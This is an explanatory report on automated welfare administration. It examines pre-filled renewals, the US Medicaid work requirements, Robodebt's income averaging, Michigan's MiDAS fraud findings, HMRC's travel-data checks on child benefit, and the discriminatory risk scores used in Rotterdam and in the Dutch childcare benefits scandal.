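The same technology can reduce the claimant's work to almost nothing, as with Dutch child benefit. The economists Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner, whose work Wu and Meyer cite, measured the effect of an automatic step of this kind in Massachusetts. The state used to enrol some low-income people in free health insurance if they qualified but had not picked a plan. When it stopped and required them to choose, enrolment fell by 33%. Those who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor.

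In an experiment published in 2012, Eric Bettinger and colleagues tested a partly pre-filled application for American student aid. Staff at tax-preparation offices used a family's tax return to complete much of the form, and helped the family with the rest. This raised the share of school-leavers who applied by about 16 percentage points, and the share who completed two years of college within three years from 28% to 36%. Families who received only information about how much aid they could get did no better than the comparison group. Because the experiment combined pre-filling with personal help, it doesn't show what a pre-filled form would achieve alone.

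Renewals can work in the same way. After the Covid-19 pandemic, American states had to recheck whether everyone on Medicaid still qualified. Many used payroll data, tax records or SNAP files to renew people's coverage without asking them for anything. Stateside's *State Regulatory Approaches to Medicaid Work Requirements* reports that success rates varied widely between states and that North Carolina's was 99%. That figure does not show how many people would have lost coverage if they had needed to fill in a form, but the Indiana results suggest that some would have.

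Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025) notes that people who qualify for one benefit often qualify for others, but that until recently most states made them apply for each separately. Some states now reuse data they already hold. According to the *EER Survey Event Transcript* (2026) from KFF, an American health research organisation, 15 states have opted to renew Medicaid using income data from SNAP, and eight using data from TANF.

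These methods help most when the state's records cover a person's circumstances. An employee with one job and a stable household may never have to fill in another form, but someone who earns cash from several people still has to prove that income.

### Checking work from 2027

American states are about to test both approaches on a large scale. Under a 2025 law, certain adults aged 19 to 64 will have to meet a work requirement to get or keep Medicaid from 1 January 2027. They can meet it by spending 80 hours a month in work, community service or a work programme, by studying at least half-time, or by having a high enough income. The rule applies to people covered by the states' expansions of Medicaid, who numbered nearly 20 million in 2025. They will have to show that they meet the requirement when they apply or renew, and they will renew twice a year instead of once. Like TANF in Indiana,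 Medicaid will then combine frequent renewals with adults who have work to report.

Supporters of Medicaid work requirements want to keep benefits from people they think don't deserve them and to save $300 billion over a decade, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office expects 5.3 million more people to be uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

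Nebraska started its Medicaid work reporting requirement early, in 2026. Galewitz (2026), in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, reports that people there are losing coverage because of paperwork. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) interprets the state's first figures the same way. A missing form doesn't show whether the person was working, so those who lost coverage may include people the law meant to exclude. They also include Eli McCreary of Omaha, who, according to Pradhan (2026) in *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, heard from a hospital that he had lost his Medicaid shortly after doctors diagnosed his kidney cancer.

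Recent changes to SNAP are another warning. The same law extended SNAP's work requirement to more people, including those aged 55 to 64. ABC News reports that participation fell by 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than forecasters had expected. Some of this is the intended effect of stricter rules. But in Arizona the number of recipients fell by about half, which state officials attributed to their own difficulties implementing the rules.

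On 13 November 2026 CMS, the federal agency responsible for Medicaid, told states that until the end of June 2027 they may check whether people meet the work requirement without denying or ending anyone's coverage solely for failing it. The agency urged states to use existing data before asking people for documents, and to test how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting information. If the data show that someone works, its deputy administrator Dan Brillman said, "that person should not have to track down paperwork to prove it". Wage records could show that many employees meet the requirement, but they are less likely to capture volunteering or casual work.

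States differ in how much they plan to ask of people. In an early 2026 KFF survey, four states, including Indiana, planned to check compliance more strictly than the law requires. Many states already process applications slowly and have long waits at call centres, as CBPP's *A Guide to Reducing Coverage Losses* points out, and some run Medicaid on computer systems that are decades old.

States have until 11 December to say whether they will use the delay. By late November about a dozen had said they would, but Iowa, whose requirement was due to start on 1 December, had declined. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes.

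## When a data match counts as proof against a claimant

Wage records can spare a Medicaid recipient some paperwork, but they can also be used to take money from a claimant. Many agencies compare their payments with tax, employment or travel data to find people they may have overpaid. The records may disagree for innocent reasons. An employer may have entered the wrong dates, or a family may have booked a flight but stayed at home. The outcome then depends largely on who has to find the cause. That party carries the burden of proof, which means it must produce evidence or lose the case.

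### Who normally proves an overpayment

A tenant who applies for help with rent has to show that they qualify. If they can't produce a lease, the office may refuse, which is reasonable because the tenant is the one asking and is likely to have the lease. If the office pays and later wants some of the money back, it normally has to show that the tenant's income was too high in the month in question, because it is now the one making the claim.

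A data match can reverse this in three steps, even if the law stays the same:

1. Software finds that the tax authority's figure for the tenant's wages is higher than the figure the tenant declared.
2. The office writes to the tenant and asks for an explanation by a certain date.
3. If the tenant doesn't reply, or can't find the payslips, the office treats the tax figure as correct and demands the money.

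At the third step the office wins without proving its claim. Silence is poor evidence of an overpayment, because the letter may have gone to an old address or the tenant may have been too frightened to open it. Missing payslips are poor evidence too, since few people keep them for years. The office could often get the wage records more easily than the tenant, especially if the law lets it demand them from employers.

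### How Robodebt turned annual pay into debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which Australia's Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, tried to recover overpaid benefits. According to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and continued under several official names until late 2019. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, later investigated it. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reprints the passages from the commission's 2023 report that explain the scheme's method.

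The department compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the pay employers had reported to the tax office for the whole financial year. If the two differed, it told the person to go online and explain. If the person did not respond, could not explain the difference or accepted the employer's figure, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period under review. It then used this average to recalculate the benefit for each fortnight and raised a debt for any benefit paid above the recalculated amount.

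An invented example shows how accurate declarations could lead to a debt. A warehouse worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then loses the job. The worker claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully declares no income. The employer reports A$26,000 to the tax office but gives the whole year as the period of employment. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight.

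| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Pay per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit claimed | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | No benefit claimed | A$425 |

The calculation for each fortnight on benefit is:

Reduction = 50% × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$425

Over 13 fortnights this gives:

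False debt = 13 × A$425 = A$5,525

The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,077.50. If the employer had given the right dates, the software would have spread the pay over the fortnights the claimant worked and found no debt.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay is the same all year. It can also favour a claimant. Someone on benefit throughout who earns A$300 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$75 of benefit, but would lose nothing if their earnings were averaged to A$150 a fortnight. The method does most harm to people who work for part of the year and claim for the rest, which is the pattern unemployment benefits are designed for. Peter Whiteford, an academic who wrote a report for the royal commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that it also works badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't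 coincide.

### Why Robodebt was unlawful

Australian law based entitlement on a person's income in each fortnight, which cannot be established by dividing an annual total by 26. Some people who received Robodebt letters probably did owe money, but officials could not tell which ones from the average. The scheme was therefore unlawful even where a debt happened to be right. The penalty had even less support, because it required evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, and officials inferred that failure from the average.

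The department had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Its compliance officers used to examine the file, talk to the recipient and ask employers for information when needed. They had reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each year. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government later extended it to five more. The expected savings depended on handling most cases without officials.

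Recipients now had to show what they had earned as long as five years earlier, although nobody had told them at the time to keep the evidence. The department had the power to get this information from employers itself. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, gave no phone number. According to a whistleblower whose account the royal commission summarised, officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that a person or employer had already supplied.

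The department could collect the money without first winning a dispute over the debt. If a recipient had not arranged repayment within 28 days, the department automatically took part of their benefit. If someone had left the benefit system, it could send debt collectors or seize their tax refunds. Someone who paid might therefore have done so because they could not disprove the debt, or because they simply gave in.

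Officials had warnings from the start. The legal magazine LSJ reports that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, raised the need for a change in the law in early 2015. The proposal that went to ministers that March did not mention averaging, and stated that income would be assessed in the same way as before. The royal commission also found the pilot's results alarming, because they implied that 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Senior managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, neither of which would reveal a false debt.

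The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records that the government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, whose government succeeded the one responsible, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) has since investigated six people whom the royal commission referred to it.

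### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The US state of Michigan had already used software to make an even more serious accusation, that claimants had committed fraud. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 and, until August 2015, used it to find people guilty of fraud without an official judging the case. An overpayment can result from an honest mistake by the claimant or the agency, but fraud requires the claimant to have misled the agency deliberately. A mismatch between two wage figures doesn't show what the claimant intended.

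Northern Express (2025) describes a woman named Martin who worked part-time while she drew unemployment benefit. Her employer paid her every two weeks, but the agency wanted her income for each week, so she divided each payment by two. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures did not match, and MiDAS classed the mismatch as fraud. She paid some of the penalties out of fear, and the state took her income tax refund.

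Michigan's penalty for fraud was 400% of the overpayment, so a person accused of fraudulently obtaining $1,000 could owe $5,000 in total. Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency couldn't reduce the penalty on its own because state law set it. A law professor named Gray told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS could send five or six notices to a claimant who would once have received one, followed by a separate finding of fraud for each. Detroit Free Press' *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* cites a court hearing at which an official confirmed that MiDAS searched claims going back six years, to the recession, when claims were unusually high.

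MiDAS is best known for an error rate of 93%, but that figure covers only some of the cases it flagged as fraud. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. The state reviewed 22,427 that the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 20,965 of them.

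The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these by May 2017 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. Across both groups, about three-quarters of the fraud findings reviewed by then were wrong. Some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake, so the figure is an error rate for fraud accusations, not for overpayments.

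Much of the error came from averaging income, as it did in Robodebt. In 72% of the reversals in the second group, the agency had averaged wages that employers reported for a whole quarter, although benefit depended on earnings in particular weeks. Staff involvement was evidently better than none, but the agency still falsely accused thousands of people. Officials who start from an average will often make the same error unless they ask for the weekly figures.

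Officials should have known about the data problem more than a year before they stopped the automatic findings, according to Government Technology, which cites records released under Michigan's freedom of information law. By August 2017 the state was refunding over $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The state kept MiDAS but required staff to verify findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) later announced a replacement. Ballotpedia's *Unemployment insurance fraud in Michigan* lists lower penalties of 100% of the overpayment for a first case and 150% for a second.

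### Flights as evidence of emigration

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. After a birth, HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, so it relies on parents to report a move abroad, and some fail to do so.

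The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, describes a 2024 pilot to find claimants who had left the UK. HMRC sent the Home Office, the interior ministry, the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline data and identified those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC then removed anyone whose employer was still reporting wages for work in the UK. It suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants, asked them to prove where they lived, and judged 61% of them ineligible.

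When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, three things changed:

- It moved the employment check from the start of the process to the end. Experienced staff were not available, and managers thought the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them.
- It sent anyone who had flown to a country in the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with 73 questions. The pilot letter had 14 questions.
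- The travel data covered the previous five years instead of one. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the expansion had begun.

Staff agreed the first two changes at a workshop without formally assessing the risks. By the end of October, HMRC had opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants and stopped their payments when each enquiry began.

The travel data record the journeys people intend to make. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that HMRC suspended payments to a family who never took their flight after their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Because the Home Office used only airline data, a family who flew out and came home by ferry could look as if they had never returned. So could people in Northern Ireland who flew home to Dublin and drove across the border. HMRC sent enquiries to 826 claimants in Northern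 Ireland, 90% of whom turned out to be eligible.

To get their money back, parents who received the long form could need passports, a birth certificate, payslips and letters from an employer, a school and a doctor. HMRC had expected eligible families to face only a "small additional administrational burden". Parents who had never left the country now had to prove it, and those who did not reply within a month lost the benefit.

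HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment and judged the evidence. The staff's role distinguishes the scheme from MiDAS, but it made little difference to parents whose payments stopped before anyone asked them for an explanation.

### Why the published figures disagree

In January 2026 HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told Parliament that HMRC had reinstated 17,048 claimants by the end of December, or 71% of the total, and had found only 5% ineligible (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). These figures made the scheme look like an almost complete failure. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) repeated the reinstatement figure as "over 70%". Five months later the National Audit Office reported that 38% of the cases were ineligible.

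Part of the difference arose because HMRC had wrongly counted cases that it screened out at the start without opening an enquiry. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises the March letter in which Marks corrected the data. Marks (2026) later gave the corrected figures month by month.

| Position | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
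|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,600 |
| End of December 2025, corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| April 2026, National Audit Office | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The rest of the difference came from timing. Eligible parents had good reason to reply quickly, and HMRC restored many payments after a phone call or a check of employment records. Ineligible cases took longer, and HMRC closed most of them in January and February. An early count would therefore make the scheme look less accurate than it was.

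The pilot's success rate also depends on what one counts. HMRC's figure of 61% leaves out people whom the employment check removed before an enquiry began. The National Audit Office put them back to make the two stages comparable:

| | Pilot | 2025 expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 34% | 37% |
| Removed by the employment check | 13% | 22% |
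| Not yet settled | 0% | 3% |

Dropping the employment check at the start does not by itself explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both columns include the people whom the check removed. HMRC attributes the fall to letting parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which probably let some ineligible claimants through. The longer travel period may also have contributed, since a family who spent a few months abroad four years ago may have been home for years. Moving the check exposed more eligible families to suspension. HMRC stopped payments to 5,327 claimants, then automatically restored them because employment records, which it could have checked first, supported the claimants' eligibility.

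The 38% is not a reliable measure of fraud either, because it includes people who had moved and simply not told HMRC. It may also include eligible people who never answered, because HMRC ended payments when claimants did not reply. In January, Marks described 5,600 people who had not responded as "deemed to have left the country". Many probably had, and a letter to their old address would not have reached them. But The Detail reports that claimants in the pilot overturned about 14% of ineligibility findings on appeal, so an unanswered letter or inadequate documents did not always mean that the family had left the country.

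### What matching can justify

Defenders of data matching argue that it finds real overpayments that agencies would otherwise miss, and the child benefit figures support them. In the pilot, HMRC found 2,245 ineligible claimants in a random sample of 200,000, or just over 1%. Of the claimants the travel data flagged, 54% were ineligible. A flagged family was therefore far more likely to be ineligible than one picked at random, even though nearly half the matches were wrong.

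Other ways of finding these overpayments could be worse for families. HMRC compared its scheme with asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time, which would put millions of people through more paperwork. Some eligible people would lose their benefit in the process, as happened with Indiana's renewals. Matching can limit the questions to a small group, and HMRC estimates that the 2025 enquiries saved £60 million of public money.

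Based on the pilot, HMRC predicted that it would save £14 for every £1 it spent, well above the usual minimum of £3. This calculation leaves out the time parents spend collecting documents. HMRC has also found the savings smaller than it hoped. It had expected £128 million in the first year, and Marks now expects the five-year total to fall short of the £350 million originally forecast.

These results justify questioning claimants after a match, but not stopping their money before they answer. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Jonathan Athow, HMRC's director general for customer strategy, told MPs that travel data should only start an enquiry. Waiting would have cost little. Child benefit for one child is about £117 a month at the 2026–27 rate, so if each of the 9,300 ineligible claimants had one child, giving them all a month's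 notice would have cost roughly £1.1 million, which HMRC could have tried to recover. Larger families would raise the cost, but it would still be small compared with the £60 million saved.

The same defence is much weaker for Robodebt. Under the older procedure, officers followed up selected discrepancies, and the royal commission thought these reviews had probably found most of the money owed for the years in question. When the department extended the search to hundreds of thousands of smaller or less certain discrepancies, it brought in many more people who owed nothing, and at the same time it stopped looking for better evidence.

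### The choices that made the difference

HMRC has used travel data under different rules since March 2026. It checks employment records first and excludes people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. The data now include ferries and Channel Tunnel trains. Parents have a month to reply before HMRC suspends the benefit and another month before it decides whether to end it. They need two kinds of evidence instead of four, and most no longer receive the 73 questions.

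| | Robodebt | MiDAS until August 2015 | Child benefit, 2025 | Child benefit since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the data could show | Total pay over a long period | Often, total pay over a quarter | Booked flights | Booked journeys by air, sea and rail |
| What the agency needed to know | Pay in each fortnight | Pay in each week, and whether the claimant lied | Where the claimant lived | Where the claimant lived |
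| Search for other evidence before acting | Usually none | None when the computer decided alone | Some checks, but not of employment | Employment and other official records |
| What the claimant faced | A debt and a 10% penalty | Repayment and a 400% penalty | Immediate suspension | Suspension after a month without a reply |

The American and Australian schemes were flawed before they contacted any claimant, because their data could not establish what the law required. More careful staff or friendlier forms would have helped some people, but an average would still not have shown what anyone earned in a given week. Other data matches provide more relevant evidence. Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026) reproduces a minister's explanation that HMRC uses student finance data to find teenagers who may have started a degree, which would end their parents' entitlement. HMRC still makes an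 enquiry before deciding, since a student might have applied for a loan and not taken up the place.

In the child benefit case, the travel data were relevant but incomplete, so the outcome depended more on what HMRC did next. By checking its own employment records, HMRC took on some of the work of proving residence. This helps employees most, because self-employed parents and those without work don't appear in these records and must still prove that they live in the country. HMRC is examining other data, including border entries and self-employed people's tax returns, but had not found another source that reliably improved its judgements by the time of the National Audit Office's report.

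An agency also has to decide what to do about people who never reply. If it treats silence as proof of innocence, someone who has emigrated can keep the benefit by ignoring letters, but treating silence as proof of guilt punishes people who are ill, have moved house or can't understand the form. HMRC still ends the benefit after repeated silence, but it now allows more time to reply and, during the first months of the new process, followed up with calls and texts. Stopping future payments because someone hasn't replied is easier to defend than reclaiming past payments, which the person has probably spent.

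The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows it. It also recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovery, so that people would not have to defend themselves against ever older claims. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. These two changes would reduce the pressure on claimants to pay debts they couldn't disprove, while still allowing agencies to use data matching.

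The early results of HMRC's new process are encouraging but incomplete. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. In nearly half of the closed cases, the claimant was ineligible. That share could rise, because ineligible cases took longer to close in 2025. HMRC has moved the scheme into normal operation and is considering a longer travel period to recover some of the lost savings, this time with safeguards for families whose absence came before their claim.

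HMRC has also shared its experience with the Department for Work and Pensions, which is considering using travel data for the benefits it administers. Many families can manage for a few weeks without child benefit, though some cannot. Mistakenly suspending Universal Credit could leave a claimant without money for rent and food while they looked for boarding passes to use as evidence.

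## Risk scores that choose whom to investigate

A risk score can put someone under investigation even when no records disagree, whereas a data match starts from a disagreement, such as a long absence by a parent who claims to live in Britain. A tenant's rent claim may be complete and correct, but if it resembles claims in which investigators once found something wrong, the software gives it a high score and an official starts asking questions. Agencies and journalists often call these fraud scores, but many of the scores estimate the chance that a claim contains any error, including an honest one.

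### How past investigations become a score

An agency usually builds such a score in four steps:

1. Officials collect the files of past investigations and mark whether each one found fraud or an error.
2. They add facts about the people investigated, such as their age, household and missed appointments.
3. Software works out which facts were more common in the files with a finding, and gives each fact a weight.
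4. The software combines the weights for every current claimant, and the agency investigates those with the highest totals.

The files cover only people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. Suppose officials investigated immigrants only after a tip-off but picked everyone else at random. Tip-offs usually lead to more findings than random picks, so the files would make immigrants look more dishonest even if they cheated no more than anyone else. The findings may also be biased. If an investigator called a missing payslip an oversight in one case and fraud in another, the software learns from both judgements.

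The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a risk score from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. It trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations (PS News, 2023). The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model used 315 pieces of information on each person, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' subjective assessments. A caseworker's poor opinion of someone could therefore affect that person's score. Some people the system flagged only had to send in documents, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly sifted through their laundry and counted their toothbrushes (Lighthouse Reports, 2023).

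Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data and reconstructed the system. In an article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, they concluded that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender and was inaccurate. Rotterdam had already paused the system in 2021, after external auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data might bias the results.

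### Why most flagged people are innocent

Even an unbiased score makes many errors when cheating is rare. Suppose an agency pays 100,000 claimants, of whom 2,000 (2%) are cheating. It investigates the 5,000 with the highest scores and finds 600 cheats. Picking 5,000 people at random would have found about 100, so the score does six times better than chance. But the agency has also investigated 4,400 people who did nothing wrong and missed 1,400 cheats.

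Share of flagged people who cheat = 600 ÷ (600 + 4,400) = 12%

This happens because the base rate, the share of cheats among all claimants, is low. The score flags only 4.5% of the 98,000 honest claimants, but that is about 4,400 people, far more than the 600 cheats it flags. If 10% of claimants cheated, and the score flagged the same proportions of cheats and honest people, about 43% of those flagged would be cheats. A score tested on files full of fraud will therefore be right less often about the people it flags when an agency applies it to ordinary claimants.

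Now suppose a quarter of the claimants belong to group A and the rest to group B. Both groups cheat at a rate of 2%, but the software flags members of group A twice as often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| Cheats | 500 | 1,500 |
| People flagged | 2,000 (8%) | 3,000 (4%) |
| Cheats found | 240 | 360 |
| Honest people investigated | 1,760 | 2,640 |
| Share of honest people investigated | 7.2% | 3.6% |
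| Cheats found per 1,000 claimants | 9.6 | 4.8 |

A flag is right 12% of the time in both groups, so an audit that checked only this would find nothing wrong. Yet an honest member of group A is twice as likely to be investigated as an honest member of group B. The agency will also record twice as much fraud per claimant in group A, because it investigated that group at twice the rate. If it trains its next model on those records and counts everyone it did not investigate as honest, that model will treat membership of group A as a sign of fraud.

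### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered day care for parents who work or study. It pays up to 96% for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the final amount later. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The report notes that paying before checking left the system open to abuse. A criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Politicians had been demanding a tougher approach to fraud since 2011, and this case added to the pressure.

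In 2013 the tax authority introduced a "risk classification model", which the human rights organisation Amnesty International describes in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Its developers chose several dozen risk factors by comparing past applications that the authority had classed as correct with those it had classed as incorrect. An application received points for each factor that applied. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent those with the highest scores to an official and immediately suspended the parents' payments. The official could label the parents as fraudsters, but received no explanation of why their score was high.

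One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it got higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor, which is hard to accept because asking whether someone is Dutch is asking about their nationality. A better defence is that foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, so the tax authority had a reason to check their status. But Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the tax authority could have done so less intrusively. It judged the use of nationality, both in the model and in searches for organised fraud, unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had unlawfully kept data on the second nationalities of Dutch citizens.

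The tax authority had misled the regulator about this. In July 2017 it wrote that it had no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The director of its benefits department corrected the statement in April 2019. Computable reports that the regulator later fined the authority €2.75 million. The state secretary for finance had accepted the regulator's conclusions, according to *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). The authority has since changed all three practices, according to a government reply to members of parliament that 1848 published.

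Parents who came under investigation then faced an all-or-nothing rule on repayment. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own contribution, could cost them the whole benefit. Suppose a family's day care costs €15,000 a year, of which the state pays €14,000 and the parents should pay €1,000. They pay only €900. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit in line with the unpaid costs:

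Proportionate repayment = €14,000 × (€100 ÷ €15,000) = €93

Under the all-or-nothing rule the parents owed €14,000. Low-income families got the largest bills because they had received the largest benefits. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

Another rule decided who could repay in instalments. If officials had labelled parents as fraudsters and the parents owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, and refused them a payment plan. It skipped the check to get through thousands of requests faster. In the example, if an official had treated the missing €100 as fraud, the family would have had to repay €14,000 at once.

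Tens of thousands of parents and children suffered as a result. Some families lost their homes, and child protection services took some children into care. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the government had done these families an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

### What the software did and what people did

The risk model selected some of these families, which stopped their payments. But legislators, judges and officials were responsible for the repayment rule. Officials also refused to tell parents which documents were missing. They had a reason to be harsh, because the tax authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, and money it should not have recovered also counted.

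Officials also chose people to investigate without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Amnesty International reports that some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published odds ratios that allow a rough comparison of the model with other routes to selection. The odds of selection are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected. A ratio of 8 means these odds were eight times as high for people of foreign descent as for others.

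| Route to investigation or penalty | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| High benefit combined with high risk | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Team investigating organised fraud | 16.10 | No figure |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Blacklist of suspected fraudsters | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The most unequal route in 2014 was the organised-fraud team, where officials picked whole groups for investigation. The ratios do not isolate the effect of nationality, because families of foreign descent may also have had lower incomes and larger benefits. The model also depended on officials, because it learned from applications they had judged. Still, switching it off would have left many families exposed to the organised-fraud team and the repayment rule. Under a proportionate repayment rule, the family in the example would still have gone through a distressing investigation,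 but would have owed only €93. The links between agencies' databases, which Peeters and Widlak blame for shutting families out of benefits, were another cause, and changing the model would not have removed them.

### Compensation in 2026

The government pays every parent it recognises as a victim at least €30,000. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and 43,753 had been successful, with an average award of about €40,400, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). About 14,740 parents got a negative answer at the first check and a positive one after a fuller review, in which they could tell their own story. The budget for the whole operation is €11.3 billion.

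According to the same report, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 individual complaints against the benefits service. The Institute found indirect discrimination in 27, direct discrimination in one and no discrimination in three. People choose whether to complain, so these cases do not show how often discrimination occurred overall.

Parents whose losses exceeded the standard award can claim more. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), a letter to parliament from state secretary Sandra Palmen, reports more than 20,000 such claims by June 2026 and forecasts about 26,000. The committee that used to assess them would have needed at least another ten to twenty years to finish. Most parents now choose between an online service, MijnHerstel, and a foundation whose staff listen to their story and then assess the damage. The online service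 can make an offer within a month and the foundation takes about three months, but four out of five parents choose the foundation, as Hart van Nederland reports in *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The foundation was handling about 300 claims a month in September and needs to reach at least 675 to meet the government's target of making every parent an offer by the end of 2027.

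*Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) describes a June report in the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation although they were not really victims. The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. The recovery agency could recognise parents as victims if the tax authority could not show that it had written to them before stopping their benefit. Government auditors have since found that a database of letters sent and received is reliable. Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete, because the database shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. Palmen refuses to reopen the cases, so parents keep the benefit of the doubt. Parents who ask for an individual calculation of their losses get less benefit of the doubt, since they must show that the problems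 with their benefits plausibly caused each loss.

A bill sent to parliament in October would clarify the steps and deadlines for municipal support and give parents abroad the same terms as parents in the Netherlands, as Enneking (2026) explains in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*. The cabinet also plans to apologise in January to the children taken into care, according to *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (Nieuws.nl, 2026).

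### Sweden and France

Scores can also treat groups unequally without using nationality. In 2024 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet examined a score that Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used to select parents claiming money for days at home with a sick child. It found that the score disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. The agency replied that its system complied with Swedish law and that anyone entitled to the benefit would get it whether or not the software had flagged them. That answers the charge of wrongful refusal, but not the unequal burden on parents who have to wait for the money and prove that a child was ill.

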